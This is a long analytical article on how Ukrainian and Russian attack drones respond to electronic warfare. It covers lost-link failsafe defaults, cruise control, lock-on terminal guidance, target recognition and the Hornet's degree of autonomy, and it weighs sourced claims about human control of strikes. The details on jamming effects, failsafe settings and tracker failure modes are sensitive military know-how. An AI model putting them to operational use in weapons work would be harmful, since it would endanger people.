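# Autonomous terminal guidance in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones under electronic warfare

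## How attack drones are controlled, and what they do when jamming cuts the link

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on small unmanned aircraft. Some only carry a camera, some drop grenades, and others, called one-way attack drones, fly into their target and explode. Most small drones need a pilot, who watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio. The radio link that carries the pilot's commands and the video is the drone's weak point, and both armies use electronic warfare, the military use of radio energy, to break it.

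Drone makers have responded to jamming partly by keeping the pilot connected. A fiber-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable as it flies and needs no radio, while a relay (a second drone, a mast or a satellite) passes on the radio signal. Drone makers have also turned to terminal guidance, in which an onboard computer takes over steering in the last stretch of flight and completes the strike after the link is lost.

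Every remotely piloted aircraft needs a lost-link default, a rule for what it does when it loses contact with its pilot. Civilian drones have a cautious default, which is to stop, return home, land, or cut the motors. With terminal guidance, an attack drone can instead continue toward its target. Whether jamming pushed the Ukrainian and Russian armies from a cautious default to this one depends on what their drones did beforehand, which varies a good deal by type.

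### The drones

Soldiers use small camera quadcopters, mainly the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI, to watch the front line and, with a simple release mechanism, to drop small bombs. The Mavic stabilizes itself and automates much of its flight. Ukrainian soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones", according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that drew on dozens of interviews, mostly with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Crews expect to get a Mavic back and fly it again.

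A first-person-view (FPV) drone is cheaper and much harder to fly. The pilot, usually wearing goggles, sees what the nose camera sees and controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, with little room for error. The flight usually ends with the drone crashing into the target. Most FPV kills occur within 3 km on either side of the forward Ukrainian positions, according to Ukrainian military statistics reported in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025). Jack Watling, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, bases his account on visits to Ukrainian units.

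The third family is fixed-wing drones. The Russian Lancet is built only to crash into a target, and can fly either a programmed mission or under an operator's control, according to a short description in EurAsian Times' *Stunning Battle Of UAVs! Ukraine’s FVP Drone ‘Crashes Into’ Russian Suicide Drone*. The Russian Molniya is cheaper and cruder, and analysts disagree about what to call it. Watling lists it among "powered bombs", which he defines as drones that nobody actively pilots. These navigate by satellite, by inertial sensors that track the drone's own motion, by cameras or terrain height, or by homing on the target's radio emissions. ISW, the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, calls the Molniya-2 a fixed-wing FPV drone, and reports that Russian units also use it to carry smaller drones forward and to relay their signals. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian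 Army study based on 38 interviews, also describes a Molniya carrying a small FPV drone to a release point, from which the smaller drone continues alone to the target. Both labels probably fit, since Russian reports describe Molniya operators watching video but also mention an autopilot.

The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran, is one of the longer-range attack drones and flies a preset route over hundreds of kilometers. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that a jet-powered version, the Geran-3, has a range of up to 1,000 km, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*. Some Gerans also carry a camera and a radio modem, so an operator can steer them onto the target if the signal reaches that far, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government.

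### What jamming does to each signal

A drone can depend on three radio signals: commands from the pilot, video sent back to the pilot, and timing signals from navigation satellites, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. A Mavic uses all three. Many FPV drones have no satellite receiver and rely only on commands and video. A Geran on a preset route can fly without commands or video, using satellite and inertial navigation.

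A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting high-power noise across the band the receiver uses. If it blocks the command signal, the drone stops receiving instructions. If it blocks the video, the drone may still respond to commands, but the pilot can no longer see where it is going, which has much the same effect on a manual attack. Spoofing replaces a signal with a false one. In this war it mostly targets satellite navigation, giving the drone a false position.

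Losing satellite navigation matters very little to an FPV pilot flying by eye, but it can seriously disrupt other drones. When testers jammed the satellite receivers of several DJI models, the drones flew off in arbitrary directions, climbing, sinking and gaining speed, and took 60 to 90 seconds to recover after the jamming stopped, according to Unmanned Airspace. The testers also briefly tried a few other makes, which held up better. Long-range drones can end up in the wrong country. In August 2025 a drone crashed in Estonia, and officials suspected it was part of a Ukrainian strike on Russia's Leningrad region. Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, blamed Russian jamming and spoofing for "pushing drones off course", SOFX reported.

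CSIS describes two ways Russian forces jam the link between pilot and drone. The first uses portable equipment to jam everything within roughly 200 to 300 meters of a valuable target, such as a tank or an artillery piece, which cuts the link on the drone's final approach. The second uses large generators and specialized equipment to jam a much wider area. With local jamming, the pilot can often see the target before losing the link, so a computer could lock onto it and steer the rest of the way. Long-range jamming cuts the link earlier in the flight, before the target is in view, and the onboard software can at most keep the drone flying until the signal returns.

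Molloy writes that FPV links mostly used two frequency bands in 2023 but had spread over a far wider range by 2025, when many video links had also gone digital and begun to hop between frequencies. There are not enough jammers along the front that cover the whole range. Molloy's interviewees say that frequencies and circuit boards changed within a single year.

Much of the interference comes from the drone's own side. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that friendly jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. According to Watling, jammers degrade friendly systems as well as hostile ones, so units have to coordinate their use, sometimes down to the single platoon, where jammers on a group of vehicles can disrupt that group's own radios. Ukrainian assault plans call for the heaviest jamming just before and during the attack. FPV drones are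 inefficient then, so commanders turn to unguided artillery.

Hills and buildings also cut links, because radio at these frequencies needs a nearly clear line between antennas, and a drone must descend to hit anything on the ground. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and wrote about it in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). According to Jalopnik's summary, *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, he complained about jamming, but also that something as small as a big tree could break the connection. Operators of the Molniya-2 lose the video when the drone dives, according to a report by the Russian defense ministry's television channel Zvezda, relayed by the news site www1.ru (2026). Zvezda attributes the loss to the speed of the dive, up to 200 km/h, but a drone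 dropping below the radio horizon would explain it at least as well. The channel adds that the loss does not matter because the drone has clearly reached its target by then, though operators could not confirm that from the screen.

### What the drone does when the link fails

DJI's public documentation for its civilian drones gives developers three possible responses to a lost controller signal: hover, land, or return home. According to the Mavic 3 manual (DJI, 2022), if the signal is missing for more than six seconds, a drone set to return home flies back to its recorded takeoff point and lands. It continues home even if the signal returns on the way.

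The free autopilot programs that hobbyists, companies and some weapon makers build on offer more choices. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, the page for multirotor craft, lists doing nothing, landing, braking to a stop, returning to launch and continuing a preprogrammed mission. The failsafe responds in the same way whether the pilot switched off the transmitter, flew out of range or lost the signal to a broken wire. An invalid entry in the settings makes the craft land. For fixed-wing craft, ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a two-stage default in which the aircraft first circles, since changing its orientation may recover the signal, and then returns to its launch point. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists landing, holding position and returning as typical responses. A copy of that guide, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, adds two more. "Terminate" turns off the flight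 controllers and moves the control surfaces to a preset position, from which a winged drone might still glide down, and "lockdown" stops the motors.

FPV drones come from racing and acrobatic flying, and their usual default when they lose signal is to fall. In Betaflight, a common program for these drones, the motors cut out by default after about a second and a half without signal, according to Oscar Liang's hobbyist guide *What’s Failsafe and How to Setup on FPV Drone*. Owners can set the drone to land or fly home instead. Flying home requires a satellite receiver and careful preparation, and Betaflight's *GPS Rescue 4.5* warns that a badly configured drone "will drop and crash" in a real signal loss. *Emergency & FailSafe*, from GEPRC, a manufacturer of ready-built FPV drones, lists "Drop" as the default on most of the company's models without satellite navigation and explains that this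 puts protecting people ahead of protecting the drone.

None of this documentation concerns weapons, and armies don't usually publish how they configure theirs. A Ukrainian workshop could have changed the setting before the first drone reached the front. Still, accounts from the war agree with the hobby manuals. According to www1.ru (2025), Zvezda praised the Molniya-2's new autopilot in November 2025 by comparing it with "ordinary FPV drones", which it said fall when they lose control because they have no such mode. Zvezda had reason to make the autopilot look good, but Ukrainian makers say the same about their own drones. An FPV drone with the right sensors can hover or return, and some may have done so, but neither the manuals nor the soldiers' accounts support this as the general default on one-way FPV drones, most of which fell.

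Each default protects something different, and jamming takes away a different part of the protection.

| Default | What it protects | What it costs under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The drone, and the chance to resume or call off the flight if the signal returns | The drone stays in view over the place where the link failed, until its battery runs low |
| Return home | The drone, and people below it if the height is safe | The mission ends; without a satellite position the return itself may fail |
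| Land | Everyone farther along the flight path | The drone comes down wherever it happens to be, possibly among the enemy |
| Shut down or terminate | Everyone farther along the flight path, at the price of the drone | Every long enough interruption destroys the drone and drops any explosive at a spot nobody chose |
| Continue | The mission | Nobody can steer the drone or call off the strike until the signal returns |

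*Navigating Through Signal Loss with DJI Drones* (2023), from SDI, an American school that trains drone pilots, recommends return-to-home when a drone loses its pilot's signal. It warns that a drone hovering over the middle of a lake is little use, and that landing on the spot is sensible only above safe, flat ground with no people around. But return-to-home needs satellite navigation. If jamming blocks that as well as the pilot's link, the drone has no position to fly by, and DJI's manual says it may hover for a while and then land. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* therefore tells civilian pilots not to press the return button when satellite navigation fails. Under heavy jamming, a Mavic set to return home from over enemy trenches can land intact on the enemy's side of the line.

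An FPV drone that shuts down a second and a half after losing its signal cannot reach a vehicle whose jammer cuts the link 300 meters away, because even at 200 km/h it needs more than five seconds to cover that distance. The shutdown rule, which protects bystanders at drone races, therefore also protects the target. It can still reduce the danger to civilians in a war by preventing the drone from flying on into a village, but the explosive lands live near where the signal was lost.

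The documented change is toward drones that keep flying when they lose the link. The VGI-9, a Ukrainian add-on for FPV drones, has what its makers call cruise control. CSIS reports that when the pilot sees the signal fail, he switches the mode on and the drone holds its height, speed and direction through the jammed zone until the link returns on the far side. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Vyriy Adds “Cruise Control” to FPV Drones to Outsmart Russian Jamming* reports that in December 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone said it had made a similar mode standard on every model, at the request of military operators and without raising the price. The pilot must still turn the mode on, with one press, while he has control of the drone, so it is more an alternative to an automatic lost-link default than strictly a default itself.

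The Molniya changed in a similar way at about the same time. In June 2025 the Ukrainian activist Serhiy Sternenko published footage of a Molniya-2 that lost control and crashed as a Ukrainian drone approached. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Disables Russian Molniya Strike UAV with Electronic Warfare* attributed the crash to possible jamming from on board the interceptor. By November Zvezda was describing an autopilot that keeps the aircraft on course until it leaves the jammed area and the operator regains control. One crash cannot establish how the Molniya-2 normally responded to jamming, but the order of events is consistent with jamming being able to bring it down and its makers later modifying it. By July 2026 a Molniya that needed no radio link had appeared, and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert, was warning of a fiber-optic version in testing, according to Euromaidan Press'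 *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

Civilian drone software also offers the "continue" setting. ArduPilot has it, and DJI's *Control Authority*, a page for developers, describes an option that lets an onboard computer carry on with its mission after the controller disconnects. The open-source autopilot INAV has it for fully automated flights beyond radio range, with a warning that it is "highly unsafe" in combination with manual flight. That warning fits an FPV attack drone in cruise control fairly well. Civilian drones using the setting follow a route planned in advance and carry no explosives, while the FPV drone carries a warhead and holds the last course its pilot set, over ground that nobody can see.

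Losing the control link hardly affects long-range drones, because they fly most of the way without a pilot. CSIS reports that Ukrainian ones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and have to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km deep along the border. Their onboard computers compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, a method called visual navigation. It guides the drone along its route but does not choose the target. Medium-range drones of Ukraine's special operations forces switch to a similar method when weather, terrain or jamming breaks the operator's connection, according to the newsletter Trench Art (2026).

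### From remote piloting to self-selected targeting

A lost-link default settles what a drone does without its pilot. Who chose the thing it hits is a separate matter, and accounts of "autonomous" drones often run the two together. A Vyriy drone in cruise control flies on without its pilot and has no target at all until the pilot returns. The usual steps from human to machine choice are these:

1. **Remote piloting.** A person flies the drone by video until impact, or until the link fails.
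2. **Assisted flight.** The drone holds a course or follows a route alone. A person still finds the target and steers the attack.
3. **Lock-on.** The pilot picks a target in the video, and the onboard computer keeps hold of it and steers the drone into it. With the VGI-9, CSIS reports, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts and has no further part once it is gone.
4. **Target recognition with approval.** Software sorts what the camera sees into classes such as truck, tank or person, and proposes targets. A person accepts or refuses.
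5. **Self-selected targeting.** The drone itself chooses which object to strike, and no person chooses or approves that object.

The definition used for the last step comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In CSIS's paraphrase, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone with lock-on doesn't meet this definition because a person selects the target, even though the drone engages it without further intervention. Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of its own when CSIS did its research, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any unmanned machine with some automatic navigation or targeting. A manufacturer who advertises an autonomous drone may therefore mean anything from the second step upward.

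"Human in the loop" is also confusing. It usually means that a person must choose or approve each target before the weapon strikes it, as a pilot does when using lock-on. CSIS uses the phrase that way when it says that Ukrainian engagement decisions remain with people. Elsewhere the same study describes a locked-on drone as proceeding "without a human in the loop", meaning that no one can intervene any more. Both descriptions are true of the same strike, because the pilot approves the target but then can't call off the attack. The farther from the target the drone locks on, the longer the pilot is unable to intervene. If a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted truck during that time, nobody can stop the strike.

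The fourth and fifth steps are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because both use the same recognition software and differ only in whether the drone waits for an operator's answer. Homing on radio emissions, a much older technology that Watling lists among the ways powered bombs navigate, raises a similar difficulty. If the crew sends the drone after a particular transmitter at a known position, people have chosen the target. If the crew sends it to an area to strike whatever transmitter it finds there, people have chosen the type of target and the place, but the drone chooses the specific transmitter.

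## What developers and operators say about lock-on without a link

Most of what the public knows about lock-on comes from people who build it, buy it or fly it. The widest collection of their accounts is in the interviews Kateryna Bondar did for a CSIS study. Journalists have since interviewed some of the same people, including Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a lock-on module for FPV drones. He spoke to the Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine*. DroneXL (2026) drew on a Times article about him, and Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, summarized a Le Monde report on soldiers who use his company's module. When the accounts in these publications agree on how lock-on works, much of the agreement may come from one company.

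Developers know how their software works and how it behaved on the test range, but they know much less about what happens in a real strike after the link fails, because the video fails with it. Pilots know which object they locked onto and what the last picture showed. They learn the rest only if someone else was watching, for instance from another drone. The Ukrainian defense ministry knows what it buys and what it orders units to do, but it makes public statements knowing that Moscow and allied governments will read them.

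All of these insiders can gain from making strong claims. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, since companies have to stand out to sell. The Fourth Law also treats lock-on as the first stage of a longer plan, and CSIS lists the later stages as automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic takeoff and landing. The company hopes that with the first three working together, a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Soldiers want more equipment, and they hold back details that the Russians could copy. Insiders are therefore easiest to believe when they admit that something doesn't work, which they often do.

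The Institute for the Study of War (2025), which has no commercial stake in lock-on, agrees with the makers that Ukraine is pursuing machine vision because of Russian electronic warfare. It dates both countries' growing interest in the technology to mid-2023 at the latest.

### One strike, from takeoff to impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9, the add-on with the cruise control mode, was one of the most widely used targeting systems. Before launch, the crew enters a PIN code. Without it the targeting function stays off, which makes a captured drone less useful to the other army. The pilot flies to the area by video, searches for a target with an enlarged view in a corner of the screen, and switches on the lock when he finds one. In The Fourth Law's demonstration of its own module, one switch put a red square around a moving truck and handed control to the onboard computer. One algorithm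 followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline as it moved.

After lock-on, the pilot can only watch the video and make small corrections. When the drone comes within range of a jammer or drops behind a row of trees, the pilot loses the video. The computer keeps steering by the drone's own camera until the drone hits the target truck, something else or the ground.

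After lock-on, a pilot can watch and perhaps intervene only until the link fails. The link may hold until impact, but if it fails one second after the lock, the decision to lock is in effect final. Since the pilot can't know beforehand when the link will fail, a careful one would have to treat every lock as irrevocable.

Besides jamming, video delay and staffing are reasons to hand over control. Bondar's interviewees described video that arrives two to three seconds late, so a pilot chasing a fast vehicle steers toward a place it has already left. For such targets, the delay may make onboard steering necessary even without jamming. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a news item about drones that work despite jamming, Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics said autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once, which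 matters to an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

Soldiers support the makers on the main point. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters that there was "absolutely no way" to hit a target 20 km away without the added guidance (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025). He was there and can judge how hard the strike was, but what he hit is less certain, since Reuters described it only as "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. According to Velhan's summary of a Le Monde report, a soldier who took part in trials of The Fourth Law's module said that it could follow a moving target from 400 m.

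### How long nobody is in control

If a local jammer reaches 250 m, the middle of the range that CSIS reports, a drone flying at an assumed 25 m/s (90 km/h) spends 10 seconds without human control. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 m, enough to step out of a house and reach a truck parked in front of it.

If the pilot locks on from 1 km away and a hill or a wide-area jammer cuts the link at that instant, the same drone needs 40 seconds to reach the target, and the walker covers 56 m in that time. A car at 50 km/h covers more than half a kilometer, so one that was outside the camera's view when the pilot chose the target can be next to it at impact.

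| Distance to the target when the link fails | Time without human control | A walking person covers | A car at 50 km/h covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 10 s | 14 m | about 140 m |
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | about 280 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 56 m | about 560 m |

A drone that locks on early may still fly only briefly without a link. If the pilot locks on at 1 km and the only jammer reaches 250 m, he has 30 seconds of video in which to notice the walker, and he loses the ability to intervene only for the last 10 seconds. The lock distance limits how long the drone can fly without a link after lock-on, but the actual time depends on where the link fails. If the video lags by two or three seconds, his last decision rests on a picture of the scene 12 or 13 seconds before impact.

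The 1 km figure comes from manufacturers. ZIR, a Ukrainian company whose kit both finds and tracks targets, gave 1 km as its lock distance, and CSIS puts the average range of target recognition at about 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions. People closer to the front give shorter distances. For The Fourth Law's module, DroneXL cites about 400 yards (366 m) from the Times and 500 m from the company's own specifications, and Velhan gives 400 to 500 m. The middle row of the table is probably closer to ordinary practice than the last row.

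A method tested in western Ukraine would greatly lengthen the time between a person's choice of target and the strike. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in which a V-BAT, an expensive American reconnaissance drone, photographed a civilian car serving as a practice target. It sent the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone, whose software had to find the same car using the D4's own camera. People had chosen that specific car, but from photographs taken before the D4 took off. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually reached the car without the operators intervening. They could presumably have intervened at a test site. However, the method is meant to extend lock-on to 100 km or more, where on many missions nobody could intervene during a 20-minute delay, which is enough time for a person to walk well over a kilometer.

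### Pixels and objects

The Kyiv Independent compares basic lock-on to the focus tracking in a digital camera. The software stores the patch of the picture that the pilot marked, finds the most similar patch in the next frame, and steers toward it. It doesn't recognize the target as a truck. When the truck drives into the shadow of a tree line, its image darkens and loses contrast, and the best match may now be a piece of sunlit road. When branches cover the truck, the software may track the branches instead. These situations aren't rare, because much of the front runs through fields divided by tree lines, which drivers and soldiers use for cover.

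Object recognition, by contrast, uses a neural network trained on many pictures of vehicles to look for vehicle shapes in each frame, so it can find the truck again when it comes out of the shade. Azhnyuk called this one of the biggest changes in his product and said it also helps with soldiers hiding among trees. He reports a much higher hit rate as a result, but the figure is preliminary and comes from one brigade. The module has a separate neural-network mode for armored targets, according to Velhan, which suggests that the method works best on large, distinctive shapes.

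Recognition also carries a risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. If the software loses the pilot's chosen truck under the trees and then finds a truck, it may have found a different one, especially in a convoy. While a failed pixel lock will often send the drone into a ditch, failed recognition can produce a direct hit on a vehicle that nobody picked. Neither CSIS nor the Kyiv Independent gives a figure for how often that happens, and after a lost link the pilot might never find out.

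### What the insiders say it cannot do

Onboard software is most useful when the drone has lost its link and can't reach a distant data center, so everything has to run on a computer that a small drone can carry. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules and software for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that his company isn't pursuing full autonomy. He said that Tesla, after ten years and enormous spending, still had no self-driving car that people could be sure of. Azhnyuk, who does want full autonomy, said that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but that mass deployment was a different challenge. This concession is somewhat more credible because he has built a business on that goal. Both men were speaking in late 2025 or after about cheap FPV drones, and the larger drones of 2026 are a harder case.

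Camera quality is another limit. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of combat video since 2022, but Bondar told the same newspaper that most of it comes from cheap analog cameras. She said software trained on this video can tell a tank from a person, "but not more than that". Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". Bondar doesn't build drones and relies on what others have told and shown her, but she also has no product to protect. A military engineer made a similar point to Le Monde. In Velhan's summary, he called reliable AI guidance "extremely difficult", especially recognizing soldiers on foot with confidence without advanced optics.

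The target categories that makers list can obscure whether a target is military. ZIR told CSIS that its software identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, tanks and several other types. These labels describe shapes, so a figure marked "infantry" may not be a soldier, and a civilian car may carry a family or an officer. ZIR trained the software on open-source data. More generally, according to the CSIS study, fog, rain, snow, darkness and decoys all degrade recognition, and built-up areas confuse even sophisticated sensors and trained operators. Drone operators describe accuracy as a "reasonable" radius, meaning that a locked drone will probably hit a tank but not a chosen spot on it. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere and that one had to allow for its mistakes.

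In a lock-on strike, a person decides, rightly or wrongly, that the figure is a soldier or the truck is military before the software takes over. The weakness Bondar describes therefore does less harm there than it would in a drone whose software picks the target. The sources disagree on whether the Hornet picks its own targets or locks on to ones a person has chosen.

### The Hornet

The Hornet is a fixed-wing one-way attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded and financed the company. Ukrainian units have flown the Hornet since 2025, and in 2026 it became their best-known weapon against trucks and fuel tankers on Russian supply roads. The maker publishes almost nothing about it. In *American Hornet*, written for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Shumlianskyi (2026) pieced together a description from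 press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage, and deliberately added nothing of his own that might help the Russians.

The crew usually communicates with the drone through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, said in August 2026 that this link can drop during a sharp maneuver or steep dive. The drone then uses lock-on to complete the attack on the target the operator marked. His remarks are secondhand, from a 24 Канал report on his interview with Business Insider.

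Speed may be a simpler explanation than the maneuver for the lost link. In October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Starlink equipment was failing on parts of the front at speeds of 130 to 161 km/h, which restricted the use of mid-range strike drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*. He didn't name the Hornet. Shumlianskyi gives it a cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h and a diving speed of up to 200 km/h, so with such a cutoff the operator would keep the link in cruise but lose it in the last seconds of the dive, even without Russian jamming.

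Shumlianskyi puts the typical lock distance at 300 to 500 m. The drone would need about 5 to 18 seconds to cover that distance, depending on how quickly it picks up speed, and in that time a person walking would move 8 to 25 m. Shumlianskyi also says the automatic dive sometimes misses.

In several accounts, a person chooses the target. Zhluktenko said that the operator makes the final decision and that Ukrainian drones are not yet fully autonomous weapons. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* relays a report by the German newspaper BILD, based on footage and information attributed to the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard. In that report, software highlights and ranks objects, and an operator approves one of them. Shumlianskyi, drawing on the Russian side's findings, describes nearly the same procedure, in which on-screen prompts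 name the type of each detected object and the operator decides which to attack.

Other sources say the Hornet can select targets without its pilot. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the drone can choose its own target once it is over Russian-held territory, and that it can recognize a truck or an armored vehicle with no connection to the pilot, though he called the precise role of AI unclear (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, Modern Ghana, 2026, translated from the French report). Janes (2026) credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", and a defense source told the publisher that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source's statement is compatible with either account, since an operator who approves a highlighted truck has also used AI targeting.

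The Ukrainian defense ministry's explanation, which covers mid-range strike drones in general, also tends to support Barros's view. An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting, puts a marker on a valid target once it recognizes one, and steers the dive. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, which reports the explanation, mentions no step at which a person approves the marker, though a ministry summary for the public may have left that step out. The ministry also seems to describe an idealized drone. It says that the system tells real equipment from decoys partly by heat, but the Hornets in the Russian reports carried daytime cameras, and a thermal camera appeared only in accounts of experiments from early spring 2026.

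The most useful account comes from an officer in Azov's unmanned systems department, whose name Altman withheld. He told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that a Hornet or a similar drone in autonomous mode can recognize a type of target and attack it with no operator involved. He added that a person "usually" decides, but that the whole process can run without one "if necessary". He then said that his unit's policy leaves the decision exclusively to the operator, because it doesn't want to rely too heavily on AI. An officer has some reason to advertise what his weapons can do and to reassure American readers, but this answer does neither well, so it seems honest. It also helps explain why the other accounts conflict. Barros and the ministry describe what the software can do, while BILD and Zhluktenko describe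 how crews normally use it.

Outsiders can't check how strictly crews keep to the policy. Azov's videos show a red square settling on a truck, and they would look the same whether or not somebody pressed a button. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the Hornet's piloting system with France 24, and the Ukrainian army didn't reply. Shumlianskyi mentions cases in which a Hornet switched targets to attack infantry, which he takes as a sign that mobile air-defense teams may be on its list of priority targets. An operator could just as well have switched targets by hand. Soldiers of another Ukrainian unit, the Khartia brigade, have said that the Bumblebee, a drone from the same maker, picks out a target from a database and can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), though "without a pilot" might mean only that lock-on finishes the attack.

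An operator can decide what a drone attacks only while the link works. If a Hornet loses its link after the operator has approved a truck, lock-on carries out the operator's choice. If it loses the link earlier, while still searching a road, the officer's "if necessary" leaves open whether the software may choose a target. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, which could destroy the drone in that case instead of letting it attack, but he doesn't say what triggers it. Nobody who has publicly described the Hornet has said what it does when the link fails before anyone has approved a target.

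The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up about 10% of all Russian efforts against drones, with nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns accounting for much of the rest. He valued the software because it lets a crew launch several drones at the same time and coordinate them better. Jamming may therefore not be the main reason for adopting the software. A more robust link wouldn't remove the incentive he described, because the main constraint is the operator's attention.

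Officially, Ukraine doesn't field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the officer's description of what his drones can do, unless the official position refers to how crews use them. The same article discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones searched for Russian soldiers, chose them and killed them without human involvement in the decision. He says the drones cut the link themselves, rather than losing it to jamming. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account, and the claim rests on his word.

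## Where lock-on fails: combat footage and controlled tests

Combat video and trials on test ranges offer a partial check on what developers and soldiers say about lock-on.

### The Lancet-3 in 2023 and 2024

Russian forces began using machine vision in mid to late 2023 with the Lancet-3, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russia said it had added AI to upgraded versions, but the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner found no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. Its article, *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, describes the drones of that year as still flown by hand.

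The Lancet's automatic lock-on mode reportedly had glitches in the winter of 2023–24. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Nobody outside the maker can tell from the clip why the drone swerved. One plausible cause is how camera trackers generally work. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of camera drones that follow people, describes trackers that score several possible matches in each new frame and follow the one with the highest score. Such a tracker always follows one of them, so if dust or a changed viewing angle lowers the vehicle's score below that of the scrap lying next to it, the drone steers for the scrap.

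A designer can set a minimum score below which the drone rejects the match. The drone then needs a default action for losing its target, in addition to the one for losing its link. A connected pilot can mark the vehicle again, but a drone on its own can only keep diving, fly past or destroy itself. The Lancet in the clip hit something. Its tracker may also have held the vehicle while the drone couldn't turn tightly enough, or an operator may have steered it wrong.

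The Institute for the Study of War reports that other footage from the period shows Lancets striking some artillery pieces and rocket launchers, but none attacking camouflaged targets. The software may have failed on those targets, or the operators may not have tried to hit them. The successful strikes don't show whether automated guidance worked, since an operator could fly a Lancet into a howitzer by hand. By February 2024, Western experts were questioning how automated the drone was and whether it could reliably recognize objects.

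### A Ukrainian drone's video in Russian hands

Most strike video comes from the side that made the strike. One exception is a clip from a Ukrainian FPV drone. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the drone's video signal, and the Telegram channel NIP Tysk published it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an interpretation of the clip by Defense Express, a Ukrainian defense news site.

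Early in the flight, the screen shows a signal-loss warning several times. At 0:56 a menu appears and the drone waits for the pilot to confirm a target. At 1:02 it locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the marked point without further input.

The headline goes further than this sequence supports. The reported signal losses all come before the lock, and the pilot must have had at least some control after them to confirm a target. Defense Express mentions no loss during the attack. The clip is therefore good evidence that the drone kept flying through signal interruptions on its approach and that its lock-on function engaged in combat, but weaker evidence that lock-on finished a strike the pilot could no longer influence.

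By default, many hobby FPV drones cut their motors about a second and a half after losing the control signal, but this one kept flying after each early warning. Either the interruptions were very short or someone had changed the setting.

Defense Express and developers also mention two other limits. The drone can't aim at a particular weak point on a vehicle, and the mission may fail if the link is permanently lost before the pilot brings the drone within reach of the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that drones had trouble staying connected from launch because Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the target. He also blamed weak guidance algorithms for his industry's slow progress.

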